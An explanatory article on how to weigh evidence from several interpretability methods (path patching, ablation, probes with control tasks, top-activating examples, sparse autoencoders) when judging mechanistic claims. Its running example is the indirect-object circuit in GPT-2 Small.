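# Combining evidence from several interpretability instruments to judge a claim about a neural network's mechanism

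## Mechanistic claims and the instruments that test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internals of trained neural networks to work out how they turn inputs into outputs. Developers set up a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network until its outputs are good, but they do not write the procedure the network follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes these numbers as implementing algorithms that, in almost all cases, the developers do not understand. To recover an algorithm, researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The narrow definition of the field in *Mechanistic?* (2024) requires an explanation that runs through the network's intermediate states, so testing inputs against outputs is not enough.

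The tests rely on instruments: procedures that yield a measurement of a network's internals. Researchers have many of these, and each can mislead.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. At first the vector encodes only the token's identity and its position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

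Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer processes each token's stream separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. Once a head has brought information about "Golden Gate" into the stream at "Bridge", an MLP layer can combine the two into a representation of the bridge itself.

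A head does two separable computations. Its query and key matrices (QK) determine an attention pattern, which gives each token a set of weightings, adding up to one, over itself and the earlier tokens. A head "attends" to a token when the weighting on it is high. Its value and output matrices (OV) determine what the head takes from the tokens it attends to and what it adds at the destination. The head's output at token *i* is the sum over *j* of A(*i*,*j*) · W_O W_V x(*j*), where A is the attention pattern and x(*j*) is the stream at token *j*. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final token into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

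Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same whatever text the model receives. Activations are the numbers the model computes on one particular text. A head's OV matrix consists of weights, while its attention pattern is an activation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the architecture to the machine that runs it; activations would then be the contents of memory during one run. In experiments, overwriting an activation alters a single run, whereas editing the weights alters every run. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that researchers have no accepted account of when the two interventions should give the same answer.

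### What a mechanistic claim asserts

A mechanistic claim states that named parts of a given model carry out a given computation on a given range of inputs. Philosophers of science also expect an account of how the parts fit together. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts, their causal interactions, and the organization through which they produce the phenomenon.

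Each of the four matters. Attention heads are convenient components because the architecture already defines them, but single heads often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues note, so they may not be the best units for describing the network's algorithm. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore want researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. The computation must also be the one the unmodified model uses, a condition that *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes explicit. A model under experimental manipulation can reach the right output by a route it doesn't normally use. Evidence gathered on one model, or on one kind of sentence, supports a claim only about that model and that kind of sentence.

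### The running example: indirect object identification

A competent reader would continue the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence and John is the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gets this right. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The result was a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. An unsigned *Case Study* of 2026 describes it as the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field, but still rates it below "mechanistically supported".

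Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random first names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. When the difference is 3.56, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of sentences, although it gave that name a mean probability of only 49%, because other words also receive some probability. Later work reports lower success rates. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%, presumably because it uses a stricter criterion than a choice between two names.

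Wang and colleagues propose that the model detects the name that occurs twice, suppresses it, and copies the remaining name to the output. They attribute these three steps to 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
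| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using what the Previous Token heads copied |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final token, turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
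| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are out of action |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output, mainly with a technique they call path patching. They run the model on the original sentence but replace one head's contribution along a chosen route with its value from a matched sentence containing three unrelated names. They hold the other heads' influence on that route constant. If the logit difference drops sharply, the route matters. Patching the direct route from each head to the logits identified 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the heads that most increase the logit difference.

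Path patching shows that those three heads matter to the output but not what they do, so Wang and colleagues turned to other instruments. The heads' attention to the indirect object averaged 0.59. Wang and colleagues also devised a copy score for the OV matrices. They took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, converted the result into logits, and checked whether the same name was among the top five. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored less than 20%. Wang and colleagues therefore called the three heads "Name Movers".

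The researchers found the S-Inhibition heads by applying the same procedure one step further back. To learn what these heads transmit, they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and recomputes everything downstream. They copied in outputs from sentences with altered names or altered name positions, and found two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first appeared. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), so the position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal. Each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and the name signal is 0 when random. With both intact the formula gives 3.30 (they measured 3.55), and with both inverted it gives −3.30 (they measured −3.16).

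There is less evidence for the early part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues tested the main Duplicate Token and Induction heads on random repeated sequences, and the heads attended as expected, but the researchers say they skipped the corresponding checks on the weights for lack of time. Their account also leaves out the MLP layers, although knocking out every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name.

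The four parts of this claim are the components, which are 26 attention heads; the computation, which is to detect, suppress and copy; the model, which is GPT-2 Small; and the inputs, which are sentences from 15 templates. A preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 Medium found a similarly small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

### What the 87% measures

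The best-known number from the study is its faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated, meaning its contribution is removed. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar and discards the information about who gave what to whom. They did not ablate the MLP layers.

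The full model's logit difference is 3.56, and the circuit's falls short of it by 0.46. That leaves 3.10, and 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. The circuit on its own recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference, a figure that holds for mean ablation and changes under other kinds. (An appendix table in the paper appears to give 2.62 for the same intact circuit, which would make it 74%. The paper does not explain the difference.)

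Measuring how much performance a circuit recovers on its own and measuring the damage done by removing it are separate experiments. They are easy to confuse but can give very different results. Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which suffices for the task. One of them alone recovers 100% of the performance, yet removing it does no damage because the other remains.

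GPT-2 Small behaved somewhat like the toy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as Backup Name Movers. They therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. Removing random heads or whole classes gave small discrepancies, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. These 26 heads are also not the only set that nearly reproduces the full model's logit difference. A simpler circuit with half as many heads, lacking the backup and negative heads among others, came within 0.1 of it, closer than the 26-head circuit.

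### Four families of evidence

An evidence family is a group of instruments that produce the same kind of signal and tend to share failure modes. A failure mode is a way in which an instrument can give a positive result although the claim is false, or a negative one although it is true. Four families cover most of the work:

- Reading activations measures what information is present inside the model during a run, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations.
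- Reading weights measures what a component is built to do, as when the OV matrix of a Name Mover turns out to copy names.
- Intervening changes something inside the model, by ablation or patching, and measures what happens to the output.
- Observing behaviour compares outputs across chosen inputs, or a circuit's outputs with those of the full model, to check whether the claimed mechanism predicts them.

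*Evidence Families*, from an anonymous website on mechanistic validity last updated in May 2026, lists six families of evidence. It treats information-theoretic measures as a separate family, though many of them can be grouped with methods that read activations. It also includes tests of the instruments' own reliability, which are evidence about the measurements and not directly about the model.

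The indirect-object study also tested its claim behaviourally. If the model works by detecting a duplicated name, duplicating the other name as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to do this, the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23%. When they repeated the subject's name instead, the share was 0.4%. The result fits the claim, but they concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing anything about the circuit.

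Every family has this sort of gap between result and conclusion. Hu and colleagues stress that a probe can recover information the model never uses, and that an ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, put the general point as "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good score supports a mechanism only under certain assumptions. One such assumption is that patching does not activate a route the model normally does not use. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions, but they chose the papers by hand and do not claim the sample is representative.

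Path patching identifies the three Name Mover heads as the main direct contributors to the right answer, and their copy scores show that their weights are well suited to copying names. Yet ablating all three reduces performance by only 5%. From the ablation alone, a researcher might conclude that the heads hardly matter. The copy score alone would show that they can copy names, but not whether the model relies on that ability in this task. Counting positive results against negative ones doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the positive results may share a flaw and the negative one may reflect compensation by other heads.

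## What different kinds of description assert

Whether the evidence for a mechanistic claim is sufficient depends on what kind of description the claim offers. For example, path patching gives good support to the claim that head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small contributes directly to the right answer in the indirect-object task, but the same evidence gives almost no support to the claim that the model has such a head because working out who receives something is useful for a language model.

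### Marr's three levels

A widely used way of sorting descriptions comes from David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*, which separates three questions about any system that processes information. The computational question is what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic question is what representations and procedure it uses. The implementational question is how physical parts carry out the procedure. Marr's levels are three ways of describing the same system. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that they are levels of analysis, not levels of organization. A head is part of a layer and a layer is part of a model, but an algorithm is not part of a computation in that sense.

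Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had earlier used four levels, and his example of the Fourier transform shows why he separated them. The transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Its mathematical definition specifies the result but not how to compute it. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would use the Fast Fourier Transform, a serial algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates would use a parallel optical algorithm. The problem determines the computation, the hardware determines the available mechanisms, and the algorithm depends on both. Marr therefore called the levels "nearly independent". Someone who knows only that a device computes Fourier transforms does not know which algorithm or hardware it uses.

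Researchers can read and overwrite every number in GPT-2 Small, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that philosophers have long debated this situation as a thought experiment. Many concluded that even unlimited recording and intervention would leave us far from a good explanation of thought. A complete list of weights and activations describes the implementation exactly but does not answer the computational and algorithmic questions.

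### Seven description modes

Mechanistic Validity, the anonymous website that also sorts evidence into families, divides Marr's levels more finely into seven "description modes", or kinds of account a claim can give. Four of them subdivide the implementational level, and encoding and procedure are separate modes. Researchers are supposed to declare the mode before the analysis, because it determines which evidence counts.

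The table gives one finding or claim about indirect object identification in each mode. The findings come from Wang and colleagues, not from the site, whose example list of components includes three heads (5.1, 7.10 and 8.11) that are not in the published circuit. The last row follows the site's wording.

| Mode | Claim about the indirect-object task | Evidence the site requires at this step |
|---|---|---|
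| Components: which parts take part | Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do the most to raise the logit difference directly | Removing or corrupting them has more effect than doing so to equally many random heads |
| Wiring: which part feeds which | The S-Inhibition heads feed the Name Movers and turn their attention away from "John" | Patching this path has much more effect than patching other paths of the same length |
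| Activation statistics: how the activations vary | The Name Movers' attention to the indirect object averages 0.59 | A representative, named set of texts, and stable results across subsamples |
| Function: what one part does to its input | A Name Mover's OV matrix copies the name the head attends to | Precise predictions of the part's output that hold on new inputs |
| Encoding: what information the activations carry | The S-Inhibition heads transmit which name to avoid and where it first appeared | The part handles a specific variable, in a stated format |
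| Procedure: what steps the model goes through | The model detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one | The steps occur in the claimed order, pass information as claimed and jointly produce the behaviour |
| Problem: what the model solves, and why | The model works out who fills the indirect-object role, which English makes predictable from the verb and earlier names | A reason why this is the right problem, and errors that fall where the problem itself is ambiguous |

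Wang and colleagues' evidence meets some of these requirements only in part. An encoding claim should state the geometric format in which the property is stored at the site. The simplest format is a direction in the residual stream. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the claim is that (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ exceeds some threshold, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the activations onto the direction for the two values and σ is the pooled spread of the projections. A stronger, causal version adds that moving an activation along the direction changes the model's behaviour as a change in the property would. Wang and colleagues have good causal evidence, since inverting the position signal and the name signal reversed the model's preference. But they swapped whole head outputs, so their experiment does not show the format in which the heads store either signal.

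A procedure has to be precise enough for someone to re-implement it. The site warns against calling a list of components, in the order they become active, an algorithm. Each step needs an operation with an input and an output. "Copy the name you attend to" meets this requirement, but "Signal the repetition", the Induction heads' role in the circuit, is much vaguer.

Mechanistic Validity's *Computational Mode* argues that claims about this circuit usually go beyond the evidence when they move from the procedure the model follows to the problem it solves. It describes most published work on the task as algorithmic evidence presented in computational language. Patching can support the three-step procedure, but it cannot show that finding the indirect object is a separate problem from coreference in general (working out which words refer to the same person). The site contrasts this with a 2023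 study by Hanna and colleagues of how GPT-2 completes phrases of the form "from X to Y" with a later year. English constrains the order of the two years, which explains why the model would compute "greater than", and the errors reportedly cluster at the boundary between right and wrong years.

By that standard, one of Wang and colleagues' results counts against the computational claim. Repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence made the model err far more often, although the problem was no more ambiguous, since John is still giving the drink and a reader still knows that Mary gets it. The errors arose because the shortcut of looking for the name that occurs twice no longer worked. The result therefore supports the claim about procedure and weakens the claim that the model is solving for grammatical roles.

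### Whether the modes form an order

The site orders six of the modes as problem > procedure > encoding > function > wiring > components, where ">" means making "strictly more commitments about the target system". Taken literally, this means a claim in one mode can be true only if the corresponding claims in every mode to its right are true.

A claim about wiring does include a claim about components, since if head 7.3 feeds head 9.9 in this task, both heads take part in it. The other steps are less secure. The copy scores measure what a Name Mover's weights do to a name, and they would be the same if the S-Inhibition heads did not exist, so a claim about function need not include one about wiring. A claim that the residual stream at some layer encodes whether a noun is plural need not name any head's function. Marr's Fourier example also counts directly against putting the problem at the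 top. The statement that GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects doesn't specify which heads do it, and neither that statement nor the statement that head 7.3 feeds head 9.9 includes the other.

The site could reply that it requires more of a computational claim than Marr did. The model's internal organization must reflect the structure of the problem, and a researcher may assign only the highest mode for which all the required evidence is in. The order could then be read as cumulative, so that a researcher must establish everything below "problem" before assigning it. But the order would then rank how much a researcher has shown, whereas the site presents it as a ranking of how much each kind of description asserts.

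Placing encoding below procedure raises a harder problem, because Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that what a part of a system represents depends on which algorithm the system implements. They say a system implements an algorithm when one can translate its states and interventions into the algorithm's variables consistently. Intervening on the system and then translating the result must always give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. They write this as τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the system, H the algorithm, i an intervention on L, and τ and ω the translations of states and interventions.

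In one example, Geiger and colleagues compare two circuits that take four bits. The stepwise circuit computes whether bits 1 and 2 match, then whether bits 3 and 4 match, and then whether those two answers agree. The direct circuit also computes whether bits 1 and 2 match, but it gets the final answer from all four bits in one step, so it has no variable for whether bits 3 and 4 match. They show that redefining the variables turns the direct circuit into the stepwise one, with every intervention on the stepwise circuit corresponding to some operation, perhaps a complicated one, on the direct circuit. Whether a device that fits both descriptions represents "bits 3 and 4 match" then depends on which algorithm one takes it to run and which operations one accepts as interventions. If this is right, researchers cannot always settle what a model encodes before working out its procedure.

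The site is also inconsistent about what the modes are. Activation statistics are one of the seven, but they have no place in the order, and no listed step leads to or from them. The omission may be deliberate, since the site calls the order partial, but it gives no reason. Mechanistic Validity's taxonomy page lists a different seven. It keeps problem, procedure and encoding, merges the rest into "implementational", and adds "architectural" (how the model distributes the work), "structural" (what the weights show before any input) and "transportable" (which features carry over to other models). Transportability concerns a claim's scope and is not a kind of description.

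Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V2 — Level–Evidence Match* has a third list, with five tags. In this list, "functional" requires only behavioural evidence, while in the main list it is the strongest of the four implementational modes. Under the page's rule, a claim with missing evidence drops to the highest tag whose requirements it fully meets. The page misapplies this rule in its worked example, on subject–verb agreement in one MLP layer. The claim drops to "representational", which requires a baseline comparison that the example's own table lists as not yet done.

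The ordering is therefore a poor guide to how much a claim asserts, but the principle behind it is sound. Evidence for one kind of description does not count towards another without further evidence specific to that other kind. This principle applies in both directions and doesn't require a ranking. For example, the list of 26 heads could be wrong even if the procedure of detecting, suppressing and copying is correct. However, a claim that names its parts does entail other kinds of description. Anyone who says that head 7.3 suppresses "John" so that head 9.9 can copy "Mary" must also accept that the two heads are connected and that each has a function.

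### Pearl's ladder

Two researchers can make the same kind of claim and still need different evidence, because one means a correlation and the other a cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung hierarchy for this distinction. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

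- Association: do two things vary together? For an activation h and an output y, the question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). Do the S-Inhibition heads' outputs differ according to which name occurs twice?
- Intervention: does changing one thing change the other? The quantity is p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation. Does replacing head 9.6's output lower the logit difference, averaged over many sentences?
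- Counterfactual: what would have happened in this very case? On one sentence that the model completed with "Mary", would it have written "John" if head 9.6 had produced something else?

A description's mode does not determine its rung on the ladder. An encoding claim is on the association rung if it means only that a probe can read the information off, but on the intervention rung if it means that the model uses the information. Joshi and colleagues place "necessary" on the counterfactual rung, although many interpretability researchers call a component necessary when ablating it harms performance on average, which is an interventional result.

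It is debatable how much the top rung adds for neural networks. In medicine, nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at once, so a counterfactual needs a model of everything about the patient that stays fixed. A network computes the same activations every time it gets the same text, so a researcher can run the sentence again with head 9.6 altered. Joshi and colleagues reply that patching performs only the middle step of Pearl's three-step recipe, which also requires inferring the hidden factors behind the original run and holding them fixed. For a question about one activation in one run, it is hard to see what those hidden factors would be. The objection is more serious for a question about a variable such as "the name to avoid", because someone has to say which activations make up that variable and what should stay the same when it changes. Joshi and colleagues list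 as an open question when patching gives the counterfactual answer in transformers.

### How far the wording outruns the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also used the ladder to measure how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. They scored 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers dated 2021 to 2026, rating each claim once for the rung its method can reach and once for the rung its wording suggests. They counted "correlates with" and "is decodable" as association, "mediates" and "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim's gap is the wording's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if that is negative.

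Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because they described patching results in the language of mechanisms. Of all claims, 12.4% were two rungs too high, as when a probing result is reported as "the model encodes X". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, against 35% for applied work. The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the pattern.

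Language models did nearly all of the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims under human oversight, and then seven models, including Opus 4.5, classified the same claims again from a fixed prompt. In this second round, the share of claims scored as having a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, with Opus 4.5 at 42%. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Agreement was 0.66 on the method's rung but 0.56 on the wording's rung, and all seven models gave the same answer for just 34% of claims. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found errors in 16%. Most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared, but in two cases the annotator had overlooked an intervention, which can make the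 gap look larger than it is.

The result depends even more on how one reads a few common words. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", and "the circuit" can mean the circuit they found. Treating the cases that rest only on such conventions as harmless lowers the rate to 47%. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes". Its scoring rules put the word on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Under the checklist, a probing paper that says "encodes" has no gap. The scoring rules also disregard hedges, so "may encode" is scored the same as "encodes".

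The figure of one half is uncertain, and the data would be compatible with anything from a third to two thirds. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite it as a sign that the findings themselves are unreliable, since they measured what a reader could take a sentence to mean, not whether the experiment was sound. The pilot is more useful for showing where wording claims more than the evidence supports. Its scoring rules count the sentence "These heads perform the IOI task" as counterfactual. An interventional version would be "Replacing these heads' outputs with their values from other sentences lowers the logit difference." This is clumsier, and it leaves open whether other heads could do the task. Names such as "Name Mover" and "S-Inhibition head" imply the stronger reading, so anyone who discusses the circuit using them repeats it.

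### Sketches, how-possibly accounts and how-actually accounts

Philosophers who study mechanisms in biology have faced a related problem, since a model can fit the data without explaining anything. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) analysed neurobiology and molecular biology as a search for mechanisms. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) uses Hodgkin and Huxley's mathematical model of the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, to show how a model can be useful without being an explanation. It then draws on later work on the action potential to show what the model lacked.

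The literature distinguishes models by how complete they are and by whether they are correct. A very detailed account may be false, and a correct one may contain almost no detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a mechanism sketch as an account with gaps that nobody can yet fill, often hidden behind filler words such as "activate" or "inhibitor". A how-possibly account describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, while a how-actually account describes the ones that do. Craver places how-plausibly accounts between the two. The entry's preferred standard is "how-actually-enough", because the accuracy a model needs depends on its intended use.

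For the indirect-object task, a programmer could write a few lines of code that find the repeated name, discard it and print the other. The code would get Wang and colleagues' basic sentences right, but that would show only that the procedure is one possible way to do the task. To show that GPT-2 Small actually works this way, researchers have to match the steps of the procedure to parts of the model, and the dependencies between steps to causal relations between those parts. Kaplan and Craver proposed a similar requirement for neuroscience in 2011, according to the encyclopedia. Their requirement excludes models that merely reproduce the inputs and outputs, though it doesn't demand every detail.

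The account of the circuit meets this requirement better for some parts than for others. The account of the Name Movers comes closest to a how-actually description, because evidence from weights, attention and path patching all ties the copying step to particular heads. "S-Inhibition" is more than a filler term because Wang and colleagues worked out which two signals those heads send. The account of the early part of the circuit is still a sketch, because it lacks weight checks and gives the MLP layers no role.

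## Evidence from reading activations and weights

Researchers can check a model's weights by calculating with its matrices, without running an experiment. Wang and colleagues could have done this for the early heads of their circuit in GPT-2 Small, but they skipped it. Probes, sparse autoencoders and attention patterns don't alter the model either, since the researcher runs it as usual and analyses the activations. The results therefore can't be side effects of an intervention, but they can still be produced by the instrument itself. A good way to test for this is to apply the instrument where there is nothing to find, such as to random labels, random directions or an untrained network.

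### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many texts, records the activations at one place in the network, and labels each with the property of interest. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *h* is the activation, *A* and *b* are learned, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. More powerful probes are small MLPs with a hidden layer. For the indirect-object task, a researcher could train a probe on the residual stream at the final token to predict which name occurs twice.

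If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information in some form. But the model may not have computed it, because a probe can learn a task from more basic information. For example, a probe for nouns and verbs could recognise each word and memorise its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for this problem and tried it on ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks.

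Their main task was to read each word's part of speech off its activation, choosing from 45 tags. For the matching control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in all sentences. "Store" might be an adverb throughout. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

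They did the same for a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. As a control, they used a random rule to attach each word to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
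| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The three part-of-speech probes are about equally accurate, but the large MLP learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On the dependency task, it did slightly better with the random rules than with English grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

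Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut there. They also fed ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and the linear probe still reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6. The untrained network had learned nothing about how words combine, so the probe was presumably using information already in the word vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, takes high selectivity to show that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property", but such encoding may be little evidence of what a network has learned.

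Two papers question the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible solver only memorises, and the task does not resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe.

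That doubt seems justified, because a probe has to recognise "store" to give it its random tag, and some activations make the word easier to recognise than others. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the word can be identified from the activations. This is less of a problem when a researcher compares two probes on the same activations than when they compare two layers.

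The control also has to match the shortcut that a probe is likely to take, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early an activation comes. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which leaves position as the only useful information. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat this control, so they must have picked up something besides position. The average margin in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

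### What a unit's top examples show

Researchers must choose a property before they can train a probe for it. When they don't know what to look for, they often start from a neuron or other unit, find the texts that activate it most strongly, and describe what those texts have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the description can depend on which texts are searched.

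Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences in different datasets. In questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events and began with dates. In novels, they described someone pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each dataset alone would have supported a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

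Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron, some contained those with the highest activations for a random direction in BERT's activation space, and some contained random sentences. The annotators did not know which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. A neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

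The result for random directions is more damaging, because they were as easy to interpret as the neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the activation space, where sentences with similar content lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other. The datasets also occupy separate regions, so the furthest sentences in one have little in common with the furthest in another. A pattern among a neuron's top examples shows that the space has structure, but not that the neuron is a meaningful unit within it.

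Some directions might still have a consistent meaning, so they also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction. This happened for 27% of the word-neuron pairs they tested in the novels, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Searching several datasets therefore catches many false labels, and testing random directions shows how often patterns appear even in directions that weren't chosen for their meaning.

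The Name Mover heads in GPT-2 Small also need to be tested on other kinds of text. Wang and colleagues measured the heads' attention on sentences from 15 templates, all of which end with a name. Their results can't show whether the heads copy only names, or whether a different label would fit them better on legal documents or computer code.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers look for better units with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

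*x* ≈ Σ *z*(*j*) · *d*(*j*)

Here *d*(*j*) is the direction of feature *j*, and *z*(*j*) is how strongly that feature is active. At any one time, *z*(*j*) is zero for nearly all features. An encoder computes the *z* values from the activation, and a decoder holds the directions. The dictionary can have 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. This makes sense if the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and researchers hope the learned features match those concepts.

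Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces, and by an automatic interpretability score. To produce the score, a language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, and a language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. A high score means that the description fits the feature, but it doesn't reveal where the pattern came from.

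Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem earlier. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues recomputed such maps after replacing the network's weights with random ones. Some widely used methods produced much the same maps as before, so their maps could hardly have explained what the network had learned. Méloux and colleagues (2025) call plausible findings in untrained networks "dead salmons", after a brain-imaging demonstration in which standard statistics detected activity in a dead salmon.

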